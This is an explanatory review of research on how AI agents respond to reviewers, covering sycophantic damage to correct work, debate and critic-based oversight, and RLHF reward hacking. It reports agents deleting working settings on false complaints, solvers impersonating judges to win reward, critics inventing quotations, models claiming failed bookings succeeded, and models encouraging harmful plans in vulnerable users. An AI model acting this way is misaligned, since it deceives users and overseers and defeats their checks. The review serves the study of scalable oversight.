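When a reviewer is wrong, an agent with access to files can do more damage by complying than a chatbot can by changing its answer. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 365 tasks in which the agent's work was correct but a later message blamed it for a problem. The files contained good reasons to keep the work, but the agent couldn't access the facts that would have shown for certain whether the work was at fault. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

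In one task, an infrastructure manager blamed a website's security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that no replacement certificate existed and that deleting the setting would disable secure connections, but deleted it anyway. Three other models kept the setting and asked the provider to check.

Claude Sonnet 5 damaged correct work in 12.5% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 19.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2% and MiniMax-M2.7 in 60.1%. Mao and colleagues measured the damage by running the finished work again, for example by attempting 60 secure connections to a website. Sonnet accepted the blame in only 3.5% of runs, so checking only its replies would have missed most of the damage.

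Agents were no better at protecting work they had just checked themselves. They cited the evidence and kept the work about 7 points less often when they had completed and verified it in the same session than when they had inherited it with saved evidence. The average damage was about the same in both cases.

*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a smaller test in which coding agents received an instruction based on a claim that the project's own documentation contradicted. In all six of its replies, Codex went along with the claim without mentioning the contradiction. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in three of six replies in one program and all six in another. Claude Code and three of the models tested in other software never did. Six replies are too few to rank the agents, but the difference between the two programs suggests that the software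 around a model matters as well as the model.

A reviewer can distort the result of a data analysis without making any false claim. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a model a summary of a study with a real, consistent effect. The model got the main conclusion wrong in none of 30 reports when the request was neutral, but in 29 of 30 when it was told to be brutally critical and look only for weaknesses, mostly by treating the effect as suspect. The model was partly following instructions, and the pressure came in the first request instead of a later comment. Still, a manager who asks for a harsher second draft could easily cause the same error.

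An improper request may do more harm when it sounds legitimate, because the agent may not refuse it. Balani and Panda describe an experiment by Asher and colleagues in which two coding agents analysed published datasets that showed little or no effect. When asked directly to produce significant results, the agents refused and called it scientific misconduct. But they searched for larger effects when the researchers presented this as a way to report uncertainty.

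The same concern arises in simulated medical consultations, with patients in place of reviewers. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) had nine models act as clinicians for simulated patients with mistaken beliefs. In one example, a patient mentioned "Vorliera syndrome", which does not exist, and within one turn Gemma 3 27B made it the leading diagnosis in place of the correct one.

### Holding on to errors

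Agents can also make the opposite mistake and keep an error after a valid correction. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten rounds of comments from a reviewer model that had access to the correct answer. The comments explained what was wrong without revealing the final answer. Accuracy rose quickly in the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. On competition mathematics, even the best models stayed 15 to 25 points below what they could have reached by making full use of the comments.

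Jiang and colleagues used another model to classify the errors that remained after ten rounds. For two versions of Claude 3.7, this classifier attributed 63% to 100% of the errors, depending on the task, to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. It attributed most of the rest to poor feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options after learning that these were wrong.

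The researchers call this "resistance", which may suggest more stubbornness than there was. A model can acknowledge that a step is wrong and still be unable to correct it. On multiplication problems with an unfamiliar set of rules, no model exceeded 20% accuracy, which looks more like a lack of skill than resistance. The researchers found no link between a model's initial confidence and its failure to improve. Generating 25 answers and discarding those already tried helped, but did not solve the problem.

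These models are several generations old, and the comments did not include the answer. In RefineBench, the feedback named the missing items, and strong models used it well. A reviewer who knows the right figure should therefore state it instead of hinting at it.

The balance of gains and losses in the worked example also depends on how often the model corrects its errors when challenged. If it corrected only 30% of them, challenging every answer would gain 9 points and lose 14.

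### Resisting pressure and accepting corrections

A good agent answers the reviewer's question, shows its evidence and says so when it disagrees. In the spreadsheet example, it would list the travel invoices, say that it found no refund and ask for the credit note before changing the total. If the manager wanted the columns in a different order, it would just reorder them. In one of Mao and colleagues' tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 replied "Holding. No new facts since round one" to an account manager who wrongly claimed that a customer was collecting files from a different location.

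Written working can help an agent keep a right answer when a reviewer wrongly challenges it. Huang and Zhang replaced some of Sonnet 4.6's answers with prepared texts and then challenged them. When the text gave only the result, a challenge raised the rate at which Sonnet abandoned a right answer by 17 to 32 percentage points. When the text included the full calculation, the increase was 4 to 6 points. Sonnet was also somewhat less likely to abandon a wrong answer when the text included a faulty calculation, although it still abandoned faulty calculations far more often than correct ones. The benefit of written working was not clear when Huang and Zhang repeated the test with new problems.

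Simple rules can prevent much of the damage from false complaints. When Mao and colleagues told two models not to undo verified work without new evidence that they could check in the files, the share of runs with damage fell from 42% to 13%. It fell to 12% with software that blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed a second time. However, all of the complaints in these tests were false. The first rule might also stop an agent from acting on a valid complaint, such as one about a refund that the manager had learned about by phone.

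Prompting models to resist wrong feedback can also make them reject many more valid corrections. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open models with groups of simulated colleagues who were all wrong or all right. On general-knowledge questions, with the strongest published prompt for resisting pressure, the share of right answers that models kept rose by 7.9 percentage points, but the share of right corrections they accepted fell by 15.3 points.

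The better the reviewer is at telling right answers from wrong ones, the less worthwhile such a prompt is. With these changes, the 70%-accurate model above would gain 5.5 points and lose 4.6 if the reviewer challenged everything. With the reviewer who challenges 70% of errors and 10% of right answers, it would gain 0.6 points and lose 3.2.

Asking models to work through the question before answering improved both rates, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, in subjects where they could usually derive the answer, but not for hard science questions or factual recall. This fits Sonnet's recalculations and suggests that an agent should recheck what it can and ask for evidence about the rest.

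Other prompts have reduced sycophancy, but the reported gains don't cover cases where the reviewer's correction was valid. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a model told to be objective made the fewest wrong changes under pressure. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) reports that having the model take a third-person perspective reduced sycophancy in debates by up to 63.8%.

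Training can produce the same trade-off. Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to keep right answers under pressure on a fact-checking task. The model then abandoned right answers 33 percentage points less often, but it also accepted valid evidence about 50 points less often. Researchers at A*STAR, a research agency in Singapore, propose training on both misleading and corrective persuasion. Ma and colleagues tried a similar mix on four models and four datasets. In 7 of the 16 model-dataset pairings, the models did not improve at both resisting pressure and accepting valid evidence.

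## Whether questioning the agent helps a reviewer judge it

Questions can help a reviewer even if the agent never revises anything. When the finance manager asked where the travel figure came from, the agent listed eleven invoices, and the manager could open each of them. Without access to the folder, the manager would have had to rely on the agent's answer. Most experiments on questioning an AI system give the reviewer no such access and measure how often the reviewer reaches the right answer.

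*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard design, called consultancy. A judge, who plays the part of the reviewer, receives a question about a science-fiction story and two possible answers but cannot read the story. An adviser who can read it argues for one answer, chosen at random, and so defends the wrong one about half the time. The judge asks questions, and the adviser replies with arguments and short quotations. The software highlights genuine quotations so the judge can trust them. When the judge has heard enough, they state how likely each answer is to be right. In the alternative design, debate, two advisers who have read the story defend opposite answers and try to refute each other.

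Real agents are right more than half the time. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which people cannot tell true outputs from false ones and the model learns only to sound truthful. But the basic situation is common. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy.

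### One adviser or two

The table shows how often judges chose the right answer in the first experiment and in a larger one from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The larger experiment used stories from the same collection.

| Study | Judges | Advisers | No adviser | One adviser | Two opposing advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
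| Michael and colleagues | People | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people with a single adviser were right 18 percentage points more often than people who saw only the question and the answers, though the two groups had different sets of questions. A second adviser added another 10 points. In the earlier experiment, a second adviser helped when the advisers were people but made no detectable difference when they were GPT-4. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. Human advisers defending the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

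Judges who questioned one adviser were also too sure of themselves. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. Someone who said 50% straight away would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 after debates between people, but −1.24 after questioning a single human adviser. The penalty for extra rounds lowered the second average by at most 0.2, so those judges would have scored slightly below −1 even without it, although 74% of their answers were right. The scoring rule heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so a judge who gives the right answer a 5% chance scores −4.3.

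Asking questions seems to matter less than hearing the other side. In Khan and colleagues' study, judges questioned the advisers in some sessions and only read a finished transcript in others. Judges were equally accurate in debates either way, which surprised the researchers because judges can use questions to steer the advisers towards whatever they are unsure about.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with models as judges. The judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all the tasks. But compared with answering alone, debate clearly helped them only on the tasks where the advisers could read an article that the judge could not. On the other tasks, it helped little or not at all, and when the judge was as strong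 as the advisers, debate made it less accurate.

### Why a persuasive adviser is hard to judge

To make advisers more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had a model generate several versions of each argument and kept the one a second model rated most convincing. In debates, this made the judge more accurate, because the adviser with the right answer gained more from it. In consultancy, it made the judge less accurate. The researchers suggest that the models already argued well for right answers, so the selection mostly improved their arguments for wrong ones. Selecting arguments this way can stand in for training a model on approval and takes less computation. Such training can also teach a model to mislead its evaluators.

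A simple calculation shows the effect on a reviewer. Suppose an adviser has the right answer with probability p, and convinces the judge with probability a when right and b when wrong. Of the answers the judge accepts, the share that is right is

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose p is 50%, a is 90%, and b is 40%, the rate at which human advisers deceived their judges. The judge then accepts 65% of all answers, 69% of the accepted answers are right, and the judge's verdict is correct in 75% of sessions. If the adviser becomes more persuasive and b rises to 80%, the judge accepts 85% of answers, but only 53% of those are right, and the judge's accuracy drops to 55%. The judge can't notice this from the conversation, because every reply sounds at least as good as before. A convincing reply is evidence that the answer is right only if an adviser with a wrong answer would have struggled to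 give the same reply.

Real agents usually argue for the answer they consider right, and Kenton and colleagues tested this too. Their adviser picked the right answer for 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the kind of task, and the judge was equally convinced whether the adviser was right or wrong. Overall accuracy can make such a judge look competent. If an agent is right 84% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of its answers whether or not they are right, the judge reaches the correct verdict 77% of the time while accepting 90% of the wrong answers. In the debate version, the judge was much better at noticing when the adviser had chosen the wrong answer, but slightly less accurate when the adviser had chosen the right one.

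Evidence is mixed on whether more rounds of questions help. Khan and colleagues found that model judges working with one adviser became more accurate over as many as six rounds, because wrong advisers gradually became less convincing. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three.

### Reviewers with opinions of their own

The judges of the science-fiction stories had no prior opinion about the answer, unlike most reviewers. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19 before and after talking to GPT-4o. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after three rounds with one adviser.

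That small change hides two large ones. The table below combines the groups that the researchers reported separately.

| One adviser, who argued for | Sessions | Judge right before | Judge right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| The wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

The judges moved about equally far towards the adviser's answer in both cases. In 140 sessions, a judge who started with the right answer questioned an adviser who was wrong, and in 71 of these the judge switched to the wrong answer.

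Confidence rose as well. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, it rose by 20% with one adviser and by 10% in a debate. Rahman and colleagues also calculated Brier scores, which measure how far people's stated confidence is from the truth (lower is better). The score was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after questioning one adviser. Judges who questioned one adviser therefore scored worse than if they had always claimed to be 50% sure, which would have given a score of 0.25.

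*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and claims about little-known technologies. Across five experiments with 507 people, the participants' accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% with one adviser and from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. Some of the improvement after debates may be due to the low starting point, since random guessing would give 50%. Models acting as judges did not reliably benefit from debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance.

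People seem to have some protection against false arguments, but mostly when they already know the subject. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models were equally persuasive arguing for true and false claims when the listener was unsure, but less persuasive arguing for false claims when the listener was already confident of the truth. However, confidence was a poor sign of knowledge, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. True claims also had less of an advantage when a model argued for them than when a person did.

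### What the reviewer can check

These experiments can be read as showing that questioning exposes errors, because an adviser with a wrong answer eventually has to say something the judge can catch, or that it mostly conveys the adviser's confidence. The results differ largely according to whether the judge could check the replies against something.

The experiments with stories support the first reading, since the judges could rely on the quotations. When Khan and colleagues removed the verified quotations and left only the arguments, model judges became less accurate in both designs. They were most accurate when they saw only the quotations. The freedom to explain therefore helped advisers defending the wrong answer, while the quotations helped those defending the right one. Judges in Kenton and colleagues' tasks with a hidden article also did best when they could read the article themselves.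 A reviewer who can open the invoices should probably do that before asking the agent to justify its total.

The COVID-19 experiment and the tests in which the adviser chose its own answer support the second reading. Rahman and colleagues' advisers cited scientific sources, but a citation protects only a judge who looks it up and understands it. Other forms of help have produced similar results. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checking facts relied too much on a model when they saw its verdict with its reasoning or confidence. Plain search results misled them less but didn't make them more accurate, so people may have ignored them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two best answers raised people's accuracy by 17 points where the AI was right, but did not significantly help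 where it was wrong.

Even verified evidence can still mislead a judge, because the adviser selects it. In Michael and colleagues' consultancies with human advisers, 52% of the judges' mistakes involved failing to get the key evidence from an adviser defending the wrong answer. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the figure was 74%. When no contrary quotation appears, the judge can't tell whether none exists or the adviser is hiding it. The same problem of partial observation affects the spreadsheet, since the travel invoices couldn't reveal the duplicate invoice in another department.

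### Critics that point out errors

An AI critic can help the reviewer by reading the agent's work and listing possible faults, including ones the reviewer has not thought to ask about. The reviewer then decides which are real. Checking a specific complaint, such as "this invoice appears twice", may be much easier than finding the fault without help.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this on summaries of stories and articles in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Reviewers who saw eight AI-written criticisms of a summary reported about 50% more flaws than reviewers who worked alone. Because the reviewers might just have accepted bad criticisms, the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Reviewers found this flaw 45% of the time with the AI's criticisms and 27% of the time without them. The summary's writer considered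 about the same share of the reviewers' criticisms valid in both cases, 71% with the AI's help and 73% without it.

OpenAI later applied the idea to computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained with RLHF to criticise answers. To create known errors, the researchers paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than did human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each task. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred a model's critique to a human one in 63% of cases.

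CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial matters far more often than people did. When reviewers started from its comments and could delete, edit or add to them, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer. Their reviews were also much more thorough than those of people working alone. The reviewers therefore helped mainly by removing false alarms. A reviewer who passed every comment on to the agent without checking would risk false complaints leading it to damage correct work.

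The researchers then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated as flawless, most of which was not code. Where the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings in only 6%. The comparison exaggerates the critic's effect, since the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. It still shows that one person's "flawless" rating was weak evidence that an answer had no flaws. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether training on the improved ratings led to better models. Their code samples were also short, unlike the large projects that agents now work on.

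Reviewers may also need help judging the critic. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people assessed a model's answers, its critiques of those answers, and its critiques of the critiques. On one set of mathematics questions, the model's answers were right 46% of the time. People judged correctly 53% of the time when they assessed the answers and 56% when they assessed the critiques. Their confidence generally rose too, and some of that increase may have been unjustified because the accuracy gains were small. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a critic is useful to a weaker model judge only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

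### Training an agent against a critic

A critic could also protect training, where an agent has many thousands of attempts to learn what its judge will accept. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, works like RLHF but uses a model's verdicts instead of people's. The researchers used difficult mathematics problems with known answers, but kept the answers out of training and used them only for measurement.

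One model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class wrote a solution as the solver, then a short argument against it as the critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged eight times whether the solver's final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share, so six favourable verdicts out of eight gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge never changed during training. In the comparison condition, there was no critic and the judge saw only the solution.

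Without the critic, the solver's reward from the judge kept rising, while its accuracy peaked and then declined. The judge's verdicts became steadily less correlated with the truth. The solver had learned to add text that imitated the judge or declared the solution correct. About 90% of its solutions contained such impersonation when training was 30% complete, and almost all did at 60%. The judge also checked less and less, and its written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

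With the critic, the solver's reward rose less and the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer. The solver didn't develop the impersonation trick, but it still skipped steps in its arguments. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with training on the true answers instead of a judge's verdicts. The critic thus closed about 45% of the gap between those two results. The researchers consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. In real tasks without known answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

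Slower training could explain part of this stability. In the debate condition, the researchers reduced the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch of training examples taught the model to solve problems, so the solver had less opportunity to learn tricks in the same number of steps. An experiment with a weakened judge that could not reason at length provides some evidence that the arguments themselves mattered. The judge was least reliable without a critic, better with one, and best when the solver could also reply to the criticism.

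The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because objecting earned it more reward. Against the weakened judge, it often made up quotations from the solution. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length, since the judge favoured long arguments. A limit of up to 150 words solved that problem but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. They also mention a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

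The critic learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately when the researchers trained it on the known answers. But it also proved difficult to train the critic to convince the judge of the correct verdict. It improved only slowly when rewarded for doing so, perhaps because the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent. The experiment had no human reviewers, who might be easier to convince or easier to fool. It also covered only problems with a single checkable answer. The researchers expect that in more subjective work, a judge will find it harder to distinguish sound arguments from merely plausible ones.

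## Experiments that train models on human approval

In the debate experiment, the solver's reward kept rising after its accuracy began to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had measured a similar pattern four years earlier and found formulas for it (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022). Developers already knew that training too much against a reward model could make answers worse, but measuring the effect with human verdicts was too expensive.

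The three researchers, who worked at OpenAI, therefore used a large reward model in place of people. They treated its scores as the true ones and used it to choose between the two answers in each pair. They then trained smaller reward models to predict those choices, and optimised a language model against the smaller models in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n answers and the developer keeps the one that the smaller reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself.

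With both methods, the true score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller reward model's score went on rising. Let d be the distance between the optimised model and the original. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) The gain in the true score was then

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

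where α describes how fast the score improves at first and β how strongly further optimisation hurts. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α / 2β and has vanished at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it vanishes at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

Larger reward models and more preference data led to better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount.

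Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's choices, but this does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods when GPT-4's preferences were used as the true score.

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

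√(the smaller of log M and K)

The reasoning is that training on comparisons resembles picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve, and the best draw improves only slowly with more draws. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation has no more information about people's preferences and may start to exploit the reward model's errors. More data raises the limit only a little. If the rule held exactly, going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 would increase the gain by about 35%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

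Developers can also collect new verdicts during training and fit a new reward model each time. Gao and colleagues calculated that k such rounds would add β × d × log k to the true score, so four rounds would add twice as much as two. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round. It also assumes that the verdicts are always right, but people who overlook a fault in one round may well overlook it in later rounds.

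The experiment measured how far a reward model's score can depart from the evaluator's verdict, but not how far the verdict can depart from the goal. The researchers acknowledge that this is its main limitation, and they cite the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object as an example of what their setup leaves out.

### Approval and correctness after training

Measuring that second gap requires human evaluators and tasks with known answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used both. In one task, the model answered a question about a long text by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program for a competition-style problem, and an average of 34 automatic tests checked whether the program was correct.

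The researchers trained one 7-billion-parameter model for each task. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing language models. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. They noticed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests. This reward matched human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts matched another's (a correlation of 0.59 versus 0.63).

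Then 35 people judged answers to the reading questions, and ten students with Python experience judged the programs. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after the training. Each task had 250 questions. Evaluators had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. Those judging answers could consult the text, but most people would need about 15 minutes to read its 5,000 tokens (word fragments). The table shows the results, with changes in percentage points.

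| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so nearly all of the additional approval widened the approval gap. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they can't have risen because training removed the obvious errors and left the subtle ones, as it did in the invented example of 100 outputs. After training with the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

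The evaluators were not careless. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions, and spent slightly longer on programs written after the training (558 seconds, compared with 540 before). But the model's arguments had become harder to fault. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one option and ended up defending the other. Afterwards, it argued consistently and made up more convincing evidence. Its programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own tests instead of reading the code. One program written after training passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The program the model had written for the same problem before training passed 58% of the full set, but the evaluator rejected it after a single test.

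As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with true correctness as the reward and had people judge 160 of the questions again. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or even fell. The false acceptance rate increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, the reward did not depend on the model's argument, and evaluators often found the arguments so unconvincing that they chose "not sure". On the programming task, evaluators' confidence better predicted whether the program was correct. The control suggests that the imperfect rewards caused most of the damage, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

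### Problems with the reading experiment

Researchers often cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll wanted to build on the study but found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026).

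They first noticed that the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of the reading questions, probably because the software had cut each text off after a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened texts no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models were not given the text, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. As a result, training did little to encourage correct answers.

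Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full text, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason in writing before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had fallen from about 52% to 50% in the original setup.

Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design. They argued that people don't have time to check a long article for every answer, that the judges in earlier debate experiments could not read the whole story either, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. But the original paper mentions neither restriction. The judges in the debate experiments could see verified quotations and often question the advisers, and the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' own study had the text in front of them. The reward models were therefore much worse informed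 than the people they stood in for.

The new experiment changed several things at once, so the critics also tested the newer model with the text cut as it was in the original experiment. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but it can't fully explain the original decline. The critics' summary nonetheless attributes the decline entirely to the missing text. The critics also repeated only one of the three training setups, partly because each run took eight powerful processors about three days.

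Most importantly, they did not repeat the human study. At 72% accuracy, 28% of answers are still wrong, and nobody has measured how often people would accept them. Training could have raised both accuracy and the false acceptance rate.

The original verdicts remain good evidence that people found the trained models' errors harder to spot. They also show that a model can learn to be more convincing without being told to mislead, at least when it often lacks the information to answer correctly and its judge can't check what it says. An agent that has to report on files it can't open might be in a similar position. But the reading results are poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, because a competent developer would normally give the model the text it is asked about.

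The programming result is more reliable. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. That could explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it. The reward was two automatic tests, not human approval, so the result is closer to SpecBench, where agents passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. It also shows that people can wrongly accept programs that exploit such tests.

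The critics do not dispute that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. Carroll himself co-authored an experiment on that kind of training.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

*RLHS* addresses consequences that evaluators cannot foresee by comparing ratings that users give right after a conversation with ratings they give once they know the outcome.

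A rating given straight away depends on what the user expects to happen. The model's words influence that expectation, so it can get a better rating by promising more. A rating given after the outcome is harder to inflate this way, because promises don't change whether the television has the right screen. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes harmful, so the researchers simulate them with a second model. In their theory, the incentive to overpromise disappears even if the simulation is inaccurate, as long as the first model's claims don't influence the simulation.

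They tested the idea with a shopping adviser. A customer chooses from three products and wants one with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the adviser can see the products' features, so the customer has to ask about them. Buying a product without the feature scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid, so the cheapest one scores 1. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters played the customers and supplied the feedback for training.

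The table shows the results for an adviser based on Llama 2. Both satisfaction and true value are on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training method | Feedback given | Satisfaction | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

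A true value of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the customers bought a product that did not meet their requirement, yet nearly all of them gave the highest rating. In one example, the adviser claimed that two products had 8K resolution when none did. The adviser trained on ratings given after the outcome told the customer that none of the three products was suitable. That adviser still did fairly well (0.12) when the much smaller Llama 2 simulated the outcomes, which supports the argument that the simulation's accuracy matters less than its independence from the adviser's claims.

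The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with advisers based on Llama 3. Participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again. They could also return the product.

| Adviser trained on | First rating (1–5) | Rating after outcome (1–5) | True value | Returned the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings before the outcome | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
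| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A company that looked only at the initial ratings would have considered the two advisers equally good. But people's initial satisfaction correlated significantly with the value they got only when they used the second adviser. For the first, a high initial rating was practically no help in judging whether the purchase was a success.

The human study tested only the finished advisers, because all the training feedback came from a model. Participants chose from a few fixed questions, received prewritten replies, and could not look up a product elsewhere. Real shoppers would probably catch some of the false claims. The study is still stronger evidence than the reading experiment in one respect, because the adviser had all the information it needed to answer honestly.

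Reviewers of agents' work face the same problem when they approve something before using it. A manager who rates a spreadsheet on delivery is rating how well it seems likely to work, whereas one who waits until the accounts department has reconciled the figures knows much more about its quality. Waiting makes feedback slower to collect, however, and it helps only if the outcome reveals the fault.

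### Learning which users to mislead

A model that learns from its users can also learn how they differ. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to users, and the researchers collected the ratings and used them to train the next version.

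In one setting, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model told them about the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations, it ignored the error or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather. This resembles the theoretical example of an agent that hides error messages while installing software. The model had already undergone safety training before it learned this behaviour from ratings alone.

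Another setting imitated conversations with a therapist. Most of the simulated users gave good ratings for responsible advice, but a minority rewarded the model for encouraging harmful plans, such as using drugs. Even when only 2% of users were in this minority, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. A random sample of 100 conversations would include, on average, only two with such users.

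Standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language did not reveal the change either. With 2% of users open to manipulation, the model scored the same after training as before. The tests included no users of the kind that triggered the behaviour.

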